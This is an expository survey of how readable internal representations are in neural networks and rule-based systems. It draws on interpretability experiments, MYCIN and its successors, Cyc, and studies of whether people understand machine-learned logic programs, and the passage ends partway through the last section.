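# Human readability of internal representations in learned and rule-based systems

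## What does it mean to read a system's internal representations?

An internal representation is a state inside a system, between its input and its output, that stands for something and affects what the system does next. In a tax program, it might be a variable named "taxable income". In a rule-based medical program, it might be an intermediate conclusion, such as "the infection is bacterial". In a neural network, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, it is a pattern of numbers, and no programmer wrote down what the numbers mean.

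Researchers want to read these states because outputs only show how a system behaved on the cases that were tested. The field is called interpretability, a term that has always been loosely defined. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers described their models as interpretable without defining the term. Here, a representation is readable if a person who studies it can say what it stands for and use it to predict the system's behaviour. It is teachable if a person or another system can learn it from a limited explanation or set of examples and apply it to new cases.

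### One puzzle, solved by a rule and by a network

Someone shows you "dog cat cat" and asks how "sun sky" should continue by the same pattern. The answer is "sky", because the second word repeats. If the example were "dog cat dog", the answer would be "sun". Researchers write the two patterns as ABB and ABA.

A programmer can solve the puzzle with a few rules, a rule being an explicit statement that certain conditions lead to a certain conclusion or action:

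- If the third word equals the first, set *pattern* to ABA. If it equals the second, set *pattern* to ABB.
- If *pattern* is ABA, output the fourth word. If it is ABB, output the fifth.

The variable *pattern* is the internal representation. It represents a relation among the first three words but not the words themselves, so "tea milk milk" would produce the same value as "dog cat cat". Changing it by hand from ABB to ABA makes the program answer "sun".

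A neural network computes with units, each of which produces one number, its activation. A unit adds up the numbers that reach it and passes the sum through a fixed function. Every connection has a weight, which multiplies the number travelling along it. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams give an example small enough to check by hand in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*. Their network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and must output 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match. The word puzzle needs the same kind of comparison. Both inputs feed the output unit and a "hidden" unit, all with weight 1. The hidden unit turns on only when its sum exceeds 1.5, which requires both inputs to be 1. It feeds the output unit with weight −2, and the output unit turns on when its own sum exceeds 0.5. Given 1 and 0, the output unit receives 1 and turns on. Given 1 and 1, it receives 1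 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off.

Without the hidden unit, no choice of weights gives the right outputs. A network that connects input directly to output gives similar outputs for similar inputs, but here 00 and 11, which differ in both bits, need the same output. The hidden unit recodes the input by adding a separate signal for when both bits are on.

In practice, training sets the weights rather than a person. It starts from an input and a target output, and measures the error as E = ½ Σ (target − output)², summed over the output units. The procedure that Rumelhart and colleagues describe then works backwards from the output, calculates how the error would change with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. After many repetitions, the network performs the task. Nothing in this process specifies what a hidden unit should stand for, and Rumelhart and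 colleagues wrote that the resulting representations surprised them.

Larger networks arrange their units in layers. The activations of one layer form a vector, a list of numbers that Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, treats as a point in a space with one axis per unit. In a plain layered network, that vector determines everything the later layers compute, so it must contain all the information about the input that they use.

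Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained a plain network of this sort on the word puzzle. Each word enters as 64 numbers, the network joins these into one vector of 1,024, four blocks of units transform it, and a last step gives every word in the vocabulary a score. The network contains no variable named *pattern*. To look for something that plays the same role, Li and Webb averaged the activations over 1,000 ABA puzzles and over 1,000 ABB puzzles built from the same words, so that the difference between the averages reflected only the pattern. They then added this difference to the activations while the network solved new puzzles. In all five training runs, the network switched every time to the answer that the other pattern would give.

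Li and Webb could not have discovered this from correct answers alone. They also trained networks on data in which each word appeared only in the A slot or only in the B slot. Those networks did almost perfectly on test puzzles of the same kind, but the swap hardly ever changed their answers.

### Transformers

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, its embedding. From then on every token position has a running vector that the layers update, known as the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens it to a shared memory, since each layer adds to it and does not overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, take this view from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework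 for Transformer Circuits*, and write one layer's work as a sum:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions. A layer has several attention heads, and each head computes a "query" for the current position and a "key" and a "value" for every position it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's value the head adds to the running vector. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small, plain network that transforms each position separately. Real models also rescale the vector, which the formula leaves out. Because the rest is addition, a researcher can ask how much each head or MLP contributed to a result.

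Li and Webb trained a small transformer on the word puzzle and found three heads in an early layer that carried out the first rule. At the third word, these heads drew on the first word in ABA examples and on the second word in ABB examples. Their output was much the same for every puzzle with the same pattern, whatever the words. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had already traced a related three-stage mechanism in the language model Llama3-70B.

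### Local and distributed codes

The hidden unit in the two-input network is easy to read because it has only one function. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, used the term "local representation" for a code with one unit for each thing represented. In a distributed representation, each thing is represented by a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns.

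*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) compares several codes a network could use for coloured shapes. Suppose there are four shapes and four colours. A purely local code has one unit for each of the sixteen combinations, so a reader needs only a list of sixteen labels. Another code has one unit per colour and one per shape, which makes eight units, each with its own label, and two are on for any object. A third needs only four units because it gives every combination its own on-off pattern, the way four bits encode sixteen numbers. A reader who knows only that one of these four units is on knows very little about the object's colour or shape. Trained networks can also store more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition.

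Distributed codes have advantages that make up for this. Hinton and colleagues imagine a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. If its patterns for chimpanzee and gorilla overlap, the weight changes that store this fact also raise its estimate of how likely gorillas are to like onions. A local code would need an extra mechanism to get the same effect. Hinton and colleagues granted that a single unit gives the theorist a convenient "handle" for attaching a name, but warned that the resulting sense of understanding "can often be illusory" when a whole pattern of interacting influences determines the behavior. Later evidence is mixed. Bau notes that some individual units seem to encode specific concepts, while many others correspond to nothing that people can identify.

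### Inspecting, naming, predicting, teaching

A person may be able to do at least four things with a representation: inspect a part, name it, predict behaviour from it, and teach it to someone else. Being able to do one does not guarantee being able to do the next.

Even in a program made of symbols, a reader can often see every symbol without knowing what concept each one stands for. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues show a short logic program in which p(X,Y) holds if there is some Z for which p1(X,Z) and p1(Z,Y) both hold, and p1(X,Y) holds if X is the father or the mother of Y. The reader has to work out that p1 means "parent" and that p therefore means "grandparent". Rule learners create intermediate concepts like p1, called invented predicates, which at first have no meaningful name. Naming concepts may be harder in neural networks, since Barez and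 colleagues allow that a network could consistently reuse a concept for which people have no word.

Correctly naming what a network represents does not always let a researcher predict its behaviour. In the sixteen-unit code for coloured shapes, a researcher could train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to detect a property from the activations, to find "red". The probe would succeed just by adding up the four units for red objects, but Olah doubts that such a network has a "red" feature. Barez and colleagues note more generally that a successful probe shows that information is present, but not whether later layers use it. Altering a direction labelled "red" may therefore leave the output unchanged.

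The swap experiment lets Li and Webb predict what their plain network will answer after they alter its activations, but it gives them little to teach. They describe how the network implements the rule as an open question. They could give a student only a recipe for averaging activations and several thousand numbers. The student could use these to rerun the swap on a computer, but would learn little from the numbers about how to recognise ABB in a new set of activations.

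The four achievements also do not form a strict sequence. A person told that John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother can work out by substitution that p(john,harry) holds without ever thinking of the word "grandparent". Muggleton and colleagues therefore measure the achievements separately. "Recognition" is how often people give an invented predicate its correct public name. "Comprehensibility" is people's average accuracy when they classify new cases using a program they have studied briefly and can no longer see.

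### Michie's three criteria

In 1988, Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, proposed weak, strong and ultra-strong criteria for machine learning. As Muggleton and colleagues restate them, a learner meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data, and the strong criterion if it also provides its hypotheses in symbolic form. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must also teach the hypothesis to people, who then perform better than they would have after studying the training data alone. Muggleton and colleagues defined this last condition so that they could test it on human participants. A learner passes when C(S, M(E)) > C(S, E), where E is the set of examples, M(E) is the program the machine learned from them, and C(S, x) is the average accuracy of a group of people S after studying x.

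An ordinary neural network that improves with practice meets the weak criterion, and Muggleton and colleagues think that most modern machine learning meets only that one. In the word puzzle, a system that printed the rules for *pattern* would meet the strong criterion. It would probably still fail the ultra-strong one, because most adults see the pattern in "dog cat cat" unaided and the printed rules could improve their performance only a little. Whether a system meets the ultra-strong criterion therefore depends on the audience and the difficulty of the concept as well as on the machine, and a system can fail it even if its hypothesis is clear.

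### Whole models and their parts

The strong criterion requires symbolic form, which also guarantees less than it seems to. Lipton distinguishes two kinds of transparency that people often confuse. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The two-input network above is both. The plain network that solves the word puzzle is not simulatable, because its four blocks involve nearly 17 million multiplications. A person doing one per second without a break would need more than six months to get the answer "sky".

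Size can make rules hard to read in the same way. Lipton argues that linear models (which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results), rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, since a big enough one may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Decomposability is fragile too. In a linear model that predicts flu risk, the weight for vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age or a weak immune system, so a reader who takes the weight at face value may draw the wrong conclusion. To match a deep network's accuracy, linear models also often need heavily engineered inputs that mean little to anyone, while the network takes in raw data.

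Lipton concedes one advantage to linear models. Their training provably converges to a unique solution, and deep learning has no such guarantee. But this advantage concerns the learning procedure and does not make a model with ten thousand weights any easier to hold in mind. His argument does not apply to small rule sets, but it counts against treating "rule-based" or "linear" as a synonym for "readable".

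### Faithfulness

The rules for *pattern* are both the computation and its explanation, whereas somebody has to produce an explanation of a neural network's computation afterwards, and it can be wrong. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the computation that produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They warn about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model reached that prediction.

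An explanation can also be useful without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that claims to highlight the words behind each answer, but highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every highlight was false. The example also bears on Michie's scale. When people study a symbolic learner's own program, they learn what the machine runs. If their scores rose instead after reading someone's explanation of a neural network, this would show that the explanation helped them, but its accuracy would still need a separate test.

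Jacovi and Goldberg would keep human judgement out of that test, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. They also expect every explanation to fail somewhere because it simplifies, so they propose grading faithfulness by model, task or region of input instead of declaring it present or absent. Barez and colleagues likewise score an explanation's accuracy separately from its value to human readers. There is no agreed measure of that accuracy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give different results depending on the task and the model, so a claim that an explanation is faithful means little unless we know which test the explanation passed.

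## Can people understand rules written by experts?

In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers built "expert systems" by interviewing specialists and writing down what they knew as rules. Such a system can show its user the rule it just applied, so there is much less doubt than with a neural network about whether the explanation matches what the system did. But a person can read the exact rule and still not understand why it is right or when to use it. This happened with MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on certain infections, including meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain.

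### How MYCIN displayed its reasoning

One of MYCIN's rules, Rule 037, amounts to this:

- If the organism is Gram-negative (it does not hold a standard stain), is shaped like a rod and can grow with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital,
- then there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.

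The number is a certainty factor. Scott, Clancey and colleagues define it in *Methods for Generating Explanations* as the strength of belief in the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold. William Clancey, who studied the rules for years, found in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the factors in many rules also reflected how important it was to consider a disease when choosing treatment, so a reader who took them for probabilities would be partly wrong.

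MYCIN chained backwards: it started from a goal and looked for rules that could achieve it. Suppose the goal is to identify an organism. Rule 003 can do this by comparing the organism with known members of its category, so finding the category becomes a new goal. Rule 037 can supply the category, but it needs the place where the patient caught the infection. No rule can work that out, so MYCIN prompts the doctor for it.

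When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY instead of answering. MYCIN then displayed Rule 037 in English and listed the conditions it had already established separately from the one it was asking about. A second WHY moved one step up the chain of rules and displayed Rule 003. HOW moved down the chain, showing how MYCIN had established a conclusion. In the consultation that Scott and colleagues print, the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, and MYCIN cites Rule 027. When the doctor asks about the stain, MYCIN answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

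Programmers wrote all of MYCIN's rules from 60 building blocks, each with an English template, and MYCIN produced its explanations by filling in the blanks. It also kept a tree of its goals, with the rules it had tried for each goal and why any had failed, so it could show users the rules it had actually run. However, its explanations of how it applied the rules relied on a description that programmers had built into the explanation routines by hand. The routines did not read the code itself, so this part of an explanation was only as accurate as the description.

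### A tutor built on the same rules

Clancey joined the project in 1975 to teach medical students from its rules. By early 1979 he had a working tutor, GUIDON, which took a student through a case and compared the student's ideas with MYCIN's. Clancey (1982) explains in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that MYCIN had done well in several formal evaluations, and that rules from experts should in theory have made sense to students.

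*From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) describes a dialogue that changed Clancey's mind. A student suggested that the bacterium *Neisseria meningitidis* was causing an infection because the patient was 34. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for this, although one of MYCIN's rules links *Neisseria* to patients between 15 and 55. MYCIN had not yet checked the rule's other conditions, so it had drawn no conclusion, and GUIDON could not identify age as the condition that carried the medical evidence. Clancey thought the student's suggestion was reasonable. The student had jumped to a likely disease from partial information, as doctors do, while MYCIN started with whether there was an infection and worked down, considering everything on the way.

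Other rules were easy to read but hard to learn from. One interpreted the protein level in spinal fluid using a table of five ranges, each with certainty factors for and against several types of meningitis. A student could look up any value in it. An expert gave Clancey a much shorter rule, which was to think of a virus below 40 and of bacteria, a fungus or tuberculosis above 100. This rule was based on the more general idea that infection of the membranes stimulates protein production, so a severe or long illness raises the level. A student could remember that idea and apply it to a new patient, but MYCIN contained only the table.

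Clancey's evidence was a close reading of the rules and a set of dialogues. It shows what a student could not have found in the rules, but not how much anyone learned from them. He also reports that people other than the original authors found the rules difficult to modify. For example, a doctor who wanted to adjust the protein table would first need to know why its numbers were correct.

### What the rules left out

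The rule that first puzzled Clancey was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled that he had known what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. The rule is correct because tetracycline, an antibiotic, binds to growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN did not contain this reason and did not need it, since the steps from age to discoloured teeth are the same for every child.

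Knowing the reason for a rule matters in unusual cases. If tetracycline is the only drug available and the infection could kill the child, a doctor who knows that the rule against tetracycline is meant to prevent stained teeth will break it. Someone who knows only the rule cannot tell whether breaking it risks stained teeth or death.

Adding reasons to a program is hard because each step of a reason has reasons of its own. The tetracycline explanation soon leads to the chemistry of how molecules bond. Clancey noticed that people are usually satisfied much earlier, once an explanation reaches something they already accept, such as the fact that nobody wants black teeth. An explanation can also help without being true. Medical students learned to connect low glucose in spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by thinking of "bacteria eating glucose", and they still found the phrase useful after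 biologists had discredited the idea.

A second rule concerns alcoholism. If the patient has meningitis, the meningitis is bacterial, there is only circumstantial evidence, the patient is over 17 and the patient is an alcoholic, then the cause may be *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2). The order of conditions joined by "and" makes no logical difference, but in MYCIN it determined which questions the program asked. The condition on age comes before the one on alcoholism so that MYCIN would not ask whether a small child drinks.

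Nothing in the rule marks the age condition as a filter. A student who read the rule literally might think that being over 17 was itself evidence for *Diplococcus*. The conditions on meningitis and bacteria are ordered for a different reason, because MYCIN narrows the diagnosis from general to specific. Some other orderings were arbitrary. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in the order programmers had entered them, so its questions jumped from one organism to another, and a student watching a consultation could not have told which sequences were worth imitating.

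Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds:

| Kind | What it consists of | In the tetracycline rule | In the alcoholism rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Categories and relations that organise the facts | Young age is one of several reasons to withhold a drug | Alcoholism is one of several conditions that weaken the body's defences |
| Strategic | A plan for what to consider, and in what order | Check for such reasons when choosing a treatment | Work down from infection to organism, and check age before asking about alcohol |
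| Support | The reason why the rule is correct | The drug discolours growing teeth | Alcoholics can breathe in their own secretions, which carry organisms from the mouth to the lungs |

Structural knowledge can be missing even where a rule looks complete. One MYCIN rule goes directly from a white blood cell count below 2.5 to a list of three bacteria. To explain it, Clancey had to supply the intermediate concepts. A low count means leukopenia, a shortage of white cells, which is a form of weakened immunity. Patients with weakened immunity are prone to infection by organisms that already live in the body, such as these three bacteria. MYCIN contained neither the word "leukopenia" nor the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

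### Making the missing knowledge explicit

*NEOMYCIN* (Clancey and Letsinger, 1981) describes a reorganised version of MYCIN that stores these kinds of knowledge separately. It has an explicit taxonomy of diseases. "Screening rules" hold relations like the one between age and alcoholism, which the old rules had expressed only through the order of their conditions. "Trigger rules" make the program consider a disease on partial evidence, such as meningitis when the patient has a stiff neck and a headache. The strategy is in "meta-rules", which govern the use of the other rules and name no diseases. For example, when two diseases under consideration differ in some feature, such as how long they last, one meta-rule makes the program ask a question that separates them.

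In a sample case, a four-year-old boy has double vision. NEOMYCIN classifies this as a neurological sign, adds meningitis to its list of possibilities and asks how many days the signs have lasted. The answer, 13, favours chronic meningitis over acute. MYCIN could not have begun this way because it relied on the doctor to suspect meningitis first. A later explanation program for NEOMYCIN answered WHY questions by citing the current task, such as testing a hypothesis, whereas MYCIN could only have cited the next rule up.

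Much of the strategy came from recordings of a doctor, Tim Beckett, teaching students at Stanford. Beckett's advice often contained no medical terms, such as when he told students to ask a few general questions before "zeroing in". Clancey and his colleagues analysed how Beckett's best student reasoned and found that the student followed the procedure Beckett had taught. This is some evidence that people can learn a strategy once someone has put it into words, but it comes from a single student, who was taught by a person.

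The reorganisation took many hours of work with the original authors to establish what their rules had been for. More formal notation did not always make the system easier to understand. When Clancey and a colleague used a logic-programming language to rewrite the code that applied the meta-rules, the program ran about ten times slower and the procedure became too obscure to read or maintain. The project concentrated on structure and strategy because Clancey regarded support knowledge as a "bottomless pit".

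Clancey later changed his mind about what support knowledge is. In the 1980s he treated it as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. By 1993 he preferred to call it a "design rationale", and thought it should record what was wrong with the previous version of a model, given how people had used it. Someone can write such a rationale only after the earlier version has been in use, and as circumstances change, people can give any number of rationales for or against the same rule. The story about teeth, unlike the rule on the screen, played no part in MYCIN's computation, so people could check it only against medicine and the authors' intentions, not against the program.

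### What the names contribute

Words like "alcoholic" and "meningitis" make MYCIN's rules much easier to understand. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned against relying on such help and called the names "wishful mnemonics". According to the glossary entry *Wishful mnemonics* (Envisioning, 2026), he complained that researchers label parts of their programs UNDERSTAND or GOAL without evidence that those parts do what the words mean. A neutral label such as G0034 would not imply an ability that the program may lack.

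His objection suggests a test that anyone can carry out on paper. MYCIN's Rule 009 concludes, with a certainty of 0.8, that an organism is *Neisseria* if its Gram stain is negative and its shape is round. With arbitrary symbols in place of the names, it becomes:

- If G1 of X is V1 and G2 of X is V2, then there is strong evidence (0.8) that G3 of X is V3.

If a programmer made the same replacements in every rule, MYCIN would draw the same conclusions from the same coded inputs. A reader could still trace each step and predict that V1 and V2 together would lead to V3, but could no longer say what the rules were about. A doctor using the system could not answer a question about the G1 of X. The names connect the rules to bacteria only through people who already know what a Gram stain is. Later experiments measured how much meaningful names help people with machine-learned rules.

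The test also separates what was in MYCIN from what its readers supplied. In the alcoholism rule, a reader can guess the purpose of the age condition from knowing that small children are not alcoholics. Once the conditions read "P4 is over 17" and "P5 is yes", the reader can't guess it, because MYCIN never contained the relation. NEOMYCIN would be easier to understand under the same test. Its screening rule would still connect P4 to P5, and the program would still use the rule to avoid an unnecessary question, so a persistent reader could work out the purpose of the connection, though not that P5 meant alcoholism. Clancey also came to doubt the title he had given his printout of the rules, "What Mycin Knows", and thought that "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate.

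Names can also go out of date while the program keeps working. MYCIN's developers used "significant" for laboratory results that deserved attention, and over time they let it cover both evidence of infection and cultures free of contamination. The program's answers remained correct because they depended only on which rules set the value and which used it. But anyone editing those rules first had to discover the double meaning. Clancey originally thought a better-organised rule language would prevent this drift, but by 1993 he saw it as an inherent part of how representations change.

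### Thousands and millions of rules

One determined person could study all of MYCIN's 400 rules. The computer manufacturer DEC used a much larger program, XCON, to work out which components a customer's machine needed. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC designed a new rule language, RIME, for its successor.

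The main difficulty was keeping the whole collection of rules consistent and up to date, rather than any single rule. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) report in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that DEC's product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain. The company split the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise. Wright and colleagues built a similar program for telephone equipment at AT&T, where some products changed almost as fast, and chose a restricted language that allowed many contradictions to be detected automatically. Product experts could follow it with a little help. However, the reasons behind the program's rules were as mixed as MYCIN's. Some constraints came from the physical structure of the equipment and others from marketing or the need to keep manufacturing cheap, so a person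 could not work them all out from how the equipment fitted together.

Cyc was a much larger project. Doug Lenat started it in 1984 to write down the common sense that people take for granted, and its individual entries are very easy to understand. For example, Lenat (1995) includes the entries that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Cyc had about a million entries at that time. PlanetKR's 2023 obituary, *Douglas B. Lenat*, gives the final scale as more than 25 million rules and more than 2,000 person-years of work. Reading them full time, at one rule every ten seconds, would take about 35 years.

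Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, argue that even long arguments from such a system are interpretable, because a person can inspect every step and the source of each piece of knowledge. They also want users to be able to keep asking "why" until they reach first principles, which MYCIN's users could not do. This is a good case that people can check an answer after the system gives it, but predicting the answer is harder. Lenat and Marcus point out that most knowledge is true only by default, and that a trustworthy system has to weigh arguments for and against a conclusion. Even after checking every step of one argument, a reader doesn't know whether an exception elsewhere among the 25 million rules would overturn it, and in practice only the machine can search for one. Some critics conclude that logic is as opaque as a neural network of the same size.

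## Can people understand rules learned by a machine?

Writing down an expert's rules by hand was so slow that builders of expert systems considered one tested rule per person per day adequate progress, according to Alen Shapiro's *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (1983). Shapiro, a student of Donald Michie in Edinburgh, argued that experts often cannot describe how they reach a decision but are good at providing examples, so a program should learn rules from the examples. Researchers had already done this for soybean diseases, and the learned rules outperformed those obtained from plant pathologists. In chess, however, a learning program produced completely correct rules that chess experts could not understand.

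### Correct trees that experts could not follow

The program was ID3, written by Ross Quinlan. It learns from examples that people have described by a fixed list of attributes and sorted into classes. From these it builds a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a class. Shapiro illustrates it with the decision to use an umbrella. The attributes are the weather (wet, dry or blustery), whether you are sheltered and whether you are already soaked. The tree tests the weather first, because you don't use an umbrella in dry or blustery weather, which covers eight of the twelve possible situations. In wet weather it tests whether you are sheltered and, if you aren't, whether you are soaked.

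A tree for a chess endgame works the same way but can have far more branches. ID3 orders the tests by how well they separate the examples, and this order may not match any plan a player would follow. Michie described one tree that was learned from every position in an endgame. It was correct and efficient, but chess experts could not understand even parts of it.

Michie used the term "human window" for the range of representations that are small enough for people to remember and simple enough for them to work through mentally. Computers can play endgames perfectly with methods that fall well outside this range. In the endgame that Shapiro found hardest, White has a king and a pawn one step from promotion, and Black has a king and a rook. A table of results for this endgame has 209,718 entries, too many for anyone to memorise. Searching ahead through every possible move takes little memory,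 but Shapiro estimated that a simple search would visit more than 8³⁸ positions to evaluate one. He wanted rules that were "brain-compatible", meaning that a person could understand them and check them mentally against any example.

He also had a practical reason. In 1975, productivity at the Hoogovens steel mill fell after the company installed an automated control system. The operators did not fully understand the system, so they stood back and intervened too late. The mill did worse than mills with traditional controls.

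### Splitting the problem into named parts

Shapiro's remedy was "structured induction". He still used ID3, but to learn the endgame in parts. A chess expert first split the question of whether White wins into smaller named questions, such as whether there is a threat of checkmate or a double attack. If a programmer could code a question directly, it became an attribute. Otherwise the expert split it again.

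Shapiro then worked upwards from the smallest questions. For each one, the expert supplied examples, ID3 learned a small tree from them, and the expert corrected the tree with more examples until it was satisfactory. The finished tree then served as a single named attribute in the tree above it. The harder endgame took nine small trees on four levels.

Shapiro also used ID3 without this structure and obtained 50 trees for the same endgame, all 100% correct. The structure was unnecessary for accuracy, but it let an expert check one small tree at a time and gave each result a chess name. The expert's rules exposed a mistake in the computer-generated table of results. The table listed one position as a win for White, although capturing the rook there leads to stalemate, a draw.

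However, people supplied the structure and the names, and ID3 only filled in the rules. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) addresses how to automate the development of concepts from examples.

### Concepts that the machine invents

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is one way for a machine to learn rules. An ILP system starts with background facts, examples for which a relation holds, and examples for which it does not. It then searches for a logic program that covers all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

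Suppose the facts say who is whose father or mother, and the system has to learn "great-grandparent". There are three steps from a great-grandparent to a great-grandchild, and each can go through a father or a mother, so the definition needs 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 clauses. One of them covers a father's mother's father, for example. A system that can invent predicates needs only three:

- p(X,Y) holds if p1(X,U), p1(U,Z) and p1(Z,Y) hold.
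- p1(X,Y) holds if X is the father of Y.
- p1(X,Y) holds if X is the mother of Y.

One more generation would double the long version to 16 clauses, while the short version would still have three. The ILP system Metagol invents predicates by filling in templates, such as "P holds for X and Y if Q holds for X and Z, and R holds for Z and Y". It can fill a slot with a known predicate, such as "father", or with a new symbol, such as p1, which it then has to define. This automates much of what Shapiro's expert did, but Metagol names the new predicate p1 rather than "parent".

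### Testing whether people understand the programs

Michie's ultra-strong criterion requires that a machine's rules be able to teach people. Muggleton and colleagues knew of no earlier documented attempt to show this. They measured comprehensibility by people's accuracy on new cases, which assumes that people can no longer see the program when they answer. In the first experiment, however, the program appeared again next to the first question.

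The analysis in that experiment covered 78 cognitive science students, all of whom had taken at least one course in Prolog, a logic-programming language. Each student studied four programs, all called p, that defined grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. For each program, they answered seven questions, such as whether p(bill,bob) was true, and suggested a meaningful name. The programs used the words "father" and "mother" for some students, and q1 and q2 for others. Two of each student's four programs used the invented predicate.

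Students who named a program correctly also answered more questions correctly:

| Program | Average score out of 7, named correctly | Average score out of 7, named wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 (28 students) | 5.15 (46) |
| Grandparent | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) |
| Ancestor | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) |

The few students who suggested no name mostly did even worse. Wrong names were often too narrow, such as "grandson" for grandparent, or too broad, such as "related" for ancestor. One student described grandparent as "X and Y are connected via an internode", which captures the structure without mentioning families.

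Students who could work through a program may also have found it easier to name, so these scores do not show that finding the name caused the better answers. In a partial test of this, some students had to suggest a name before answering the questions and others afterwards. Naming first did not generally help. In a pilot study, some students had named the predicates in their notes without being asked, so people may use names when they find them helpful but gain little from being told to.

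Students scored higher on all four programs when they saw the familiar words "father" and "mother" instead of the symbols q1 and q2, but the difference was statistically significant only for grandfather, where Muggleton and colleagues estimated it at about one and a half questions. The invented predicate had no consistent benefit. Even for great-grandparent, where it replaced eight clauses with three, it seemed to help only students who saw unfamiliar symbols and named the program last, and that result was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

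Ancestor was the hardest program although it has only four clauses, so a program's length is a poor guide to its difficulty. Ancestor is recursive, meaning that its definition refers to itself: X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y, or if X is a parent of an ancestor of Y. A reader therefore has to apply the same rule repeatedly and keep track of the steps.

### A rule that people could use but not find

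In the second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as chemistry. The 43 participants, again students with a background in Prolog, read about substances with names like "aa" and "ab" and two kinds of reaction between them. They also saw which pairs of substances were linked by a chain of reactions that released energy. From these examples, Metagol had learned a rule with four clauses and no invented predicate.

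One group of 22 students first tried to find the rule themselves. Thirteen wrote down an answer, and only one was right. The other 21 students averaged 1.76 out of 7 when they classified new cases, and 5.24 after they saw Metagol's rule. A second group of 21 saw the rule without trying to find it first and averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24.

If the questions had the same format as in the first experiment, guessing on the five true-or-false ones would have earned 2.5 points on average. The score of 1.76 therefore probably means that many students chose "don't know", and some of the improvement may reflect greater willingness to answer. But 5.24 is too high to be the result of guessing. Practice does not explain the improvement either, because the second group had not taken the test before and also scored well above 1.76. Muggleton and colleagues concluded that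 some relations are hard for people to discover but easy to apply once someone states them.

This is good evidence that a machine can teach people a rule, but only for very small programs and people who already know how to read them. No program in either experiment had more than eight clauses. Experience seems to matter. In the pilot study, 13 of 16 computer science students at Imperial College London, who had a stronger background in Prolog, answered every question correctly.

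### Explanations that make people worse

A correct rule can also interfere with learning. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people a game in which players take turns to occupy nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding all three territories on an island or three with the same resource. The game is noughts and crosses, disguised so that participants would be less likely to rely on what they already knew.

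Ai and colleagues had participants choose moves in 15 positions, practise on nine more and then take a test on rotated and flipped versions of the first 15. During practice, everyone was told which of two moves was correct, and one group also received explanations in words and pictures, based on rules that an ILP system had learned. Compared with people who learned unaided, those who saw the explanations were more accurate when the rules were short and easy to apply, but significantly less accurate when the rules were long or hard to apply.

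To explain this, Ai and colleagues proposed a "cognitive window" with two limits, which gives a more exact form to the idea behind Michie's human window. The first limit concerns learning the rule. They assume that people search through possible rules much as an ILP system does. If there are *m* templates with at most *j* conditions each, and *p* predicates to put into them, then a program of *n* clauses can take up to

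mⁿ × p^((1+j)n)

forms. With four templates, two conditions and five predicates, there are 4 × 5³ = 500 possible clauses and 125 million possible programs of three clauses. Ai and colleagues conjecture that explanations become harmful when this number exceeds what a given group of people can handle.

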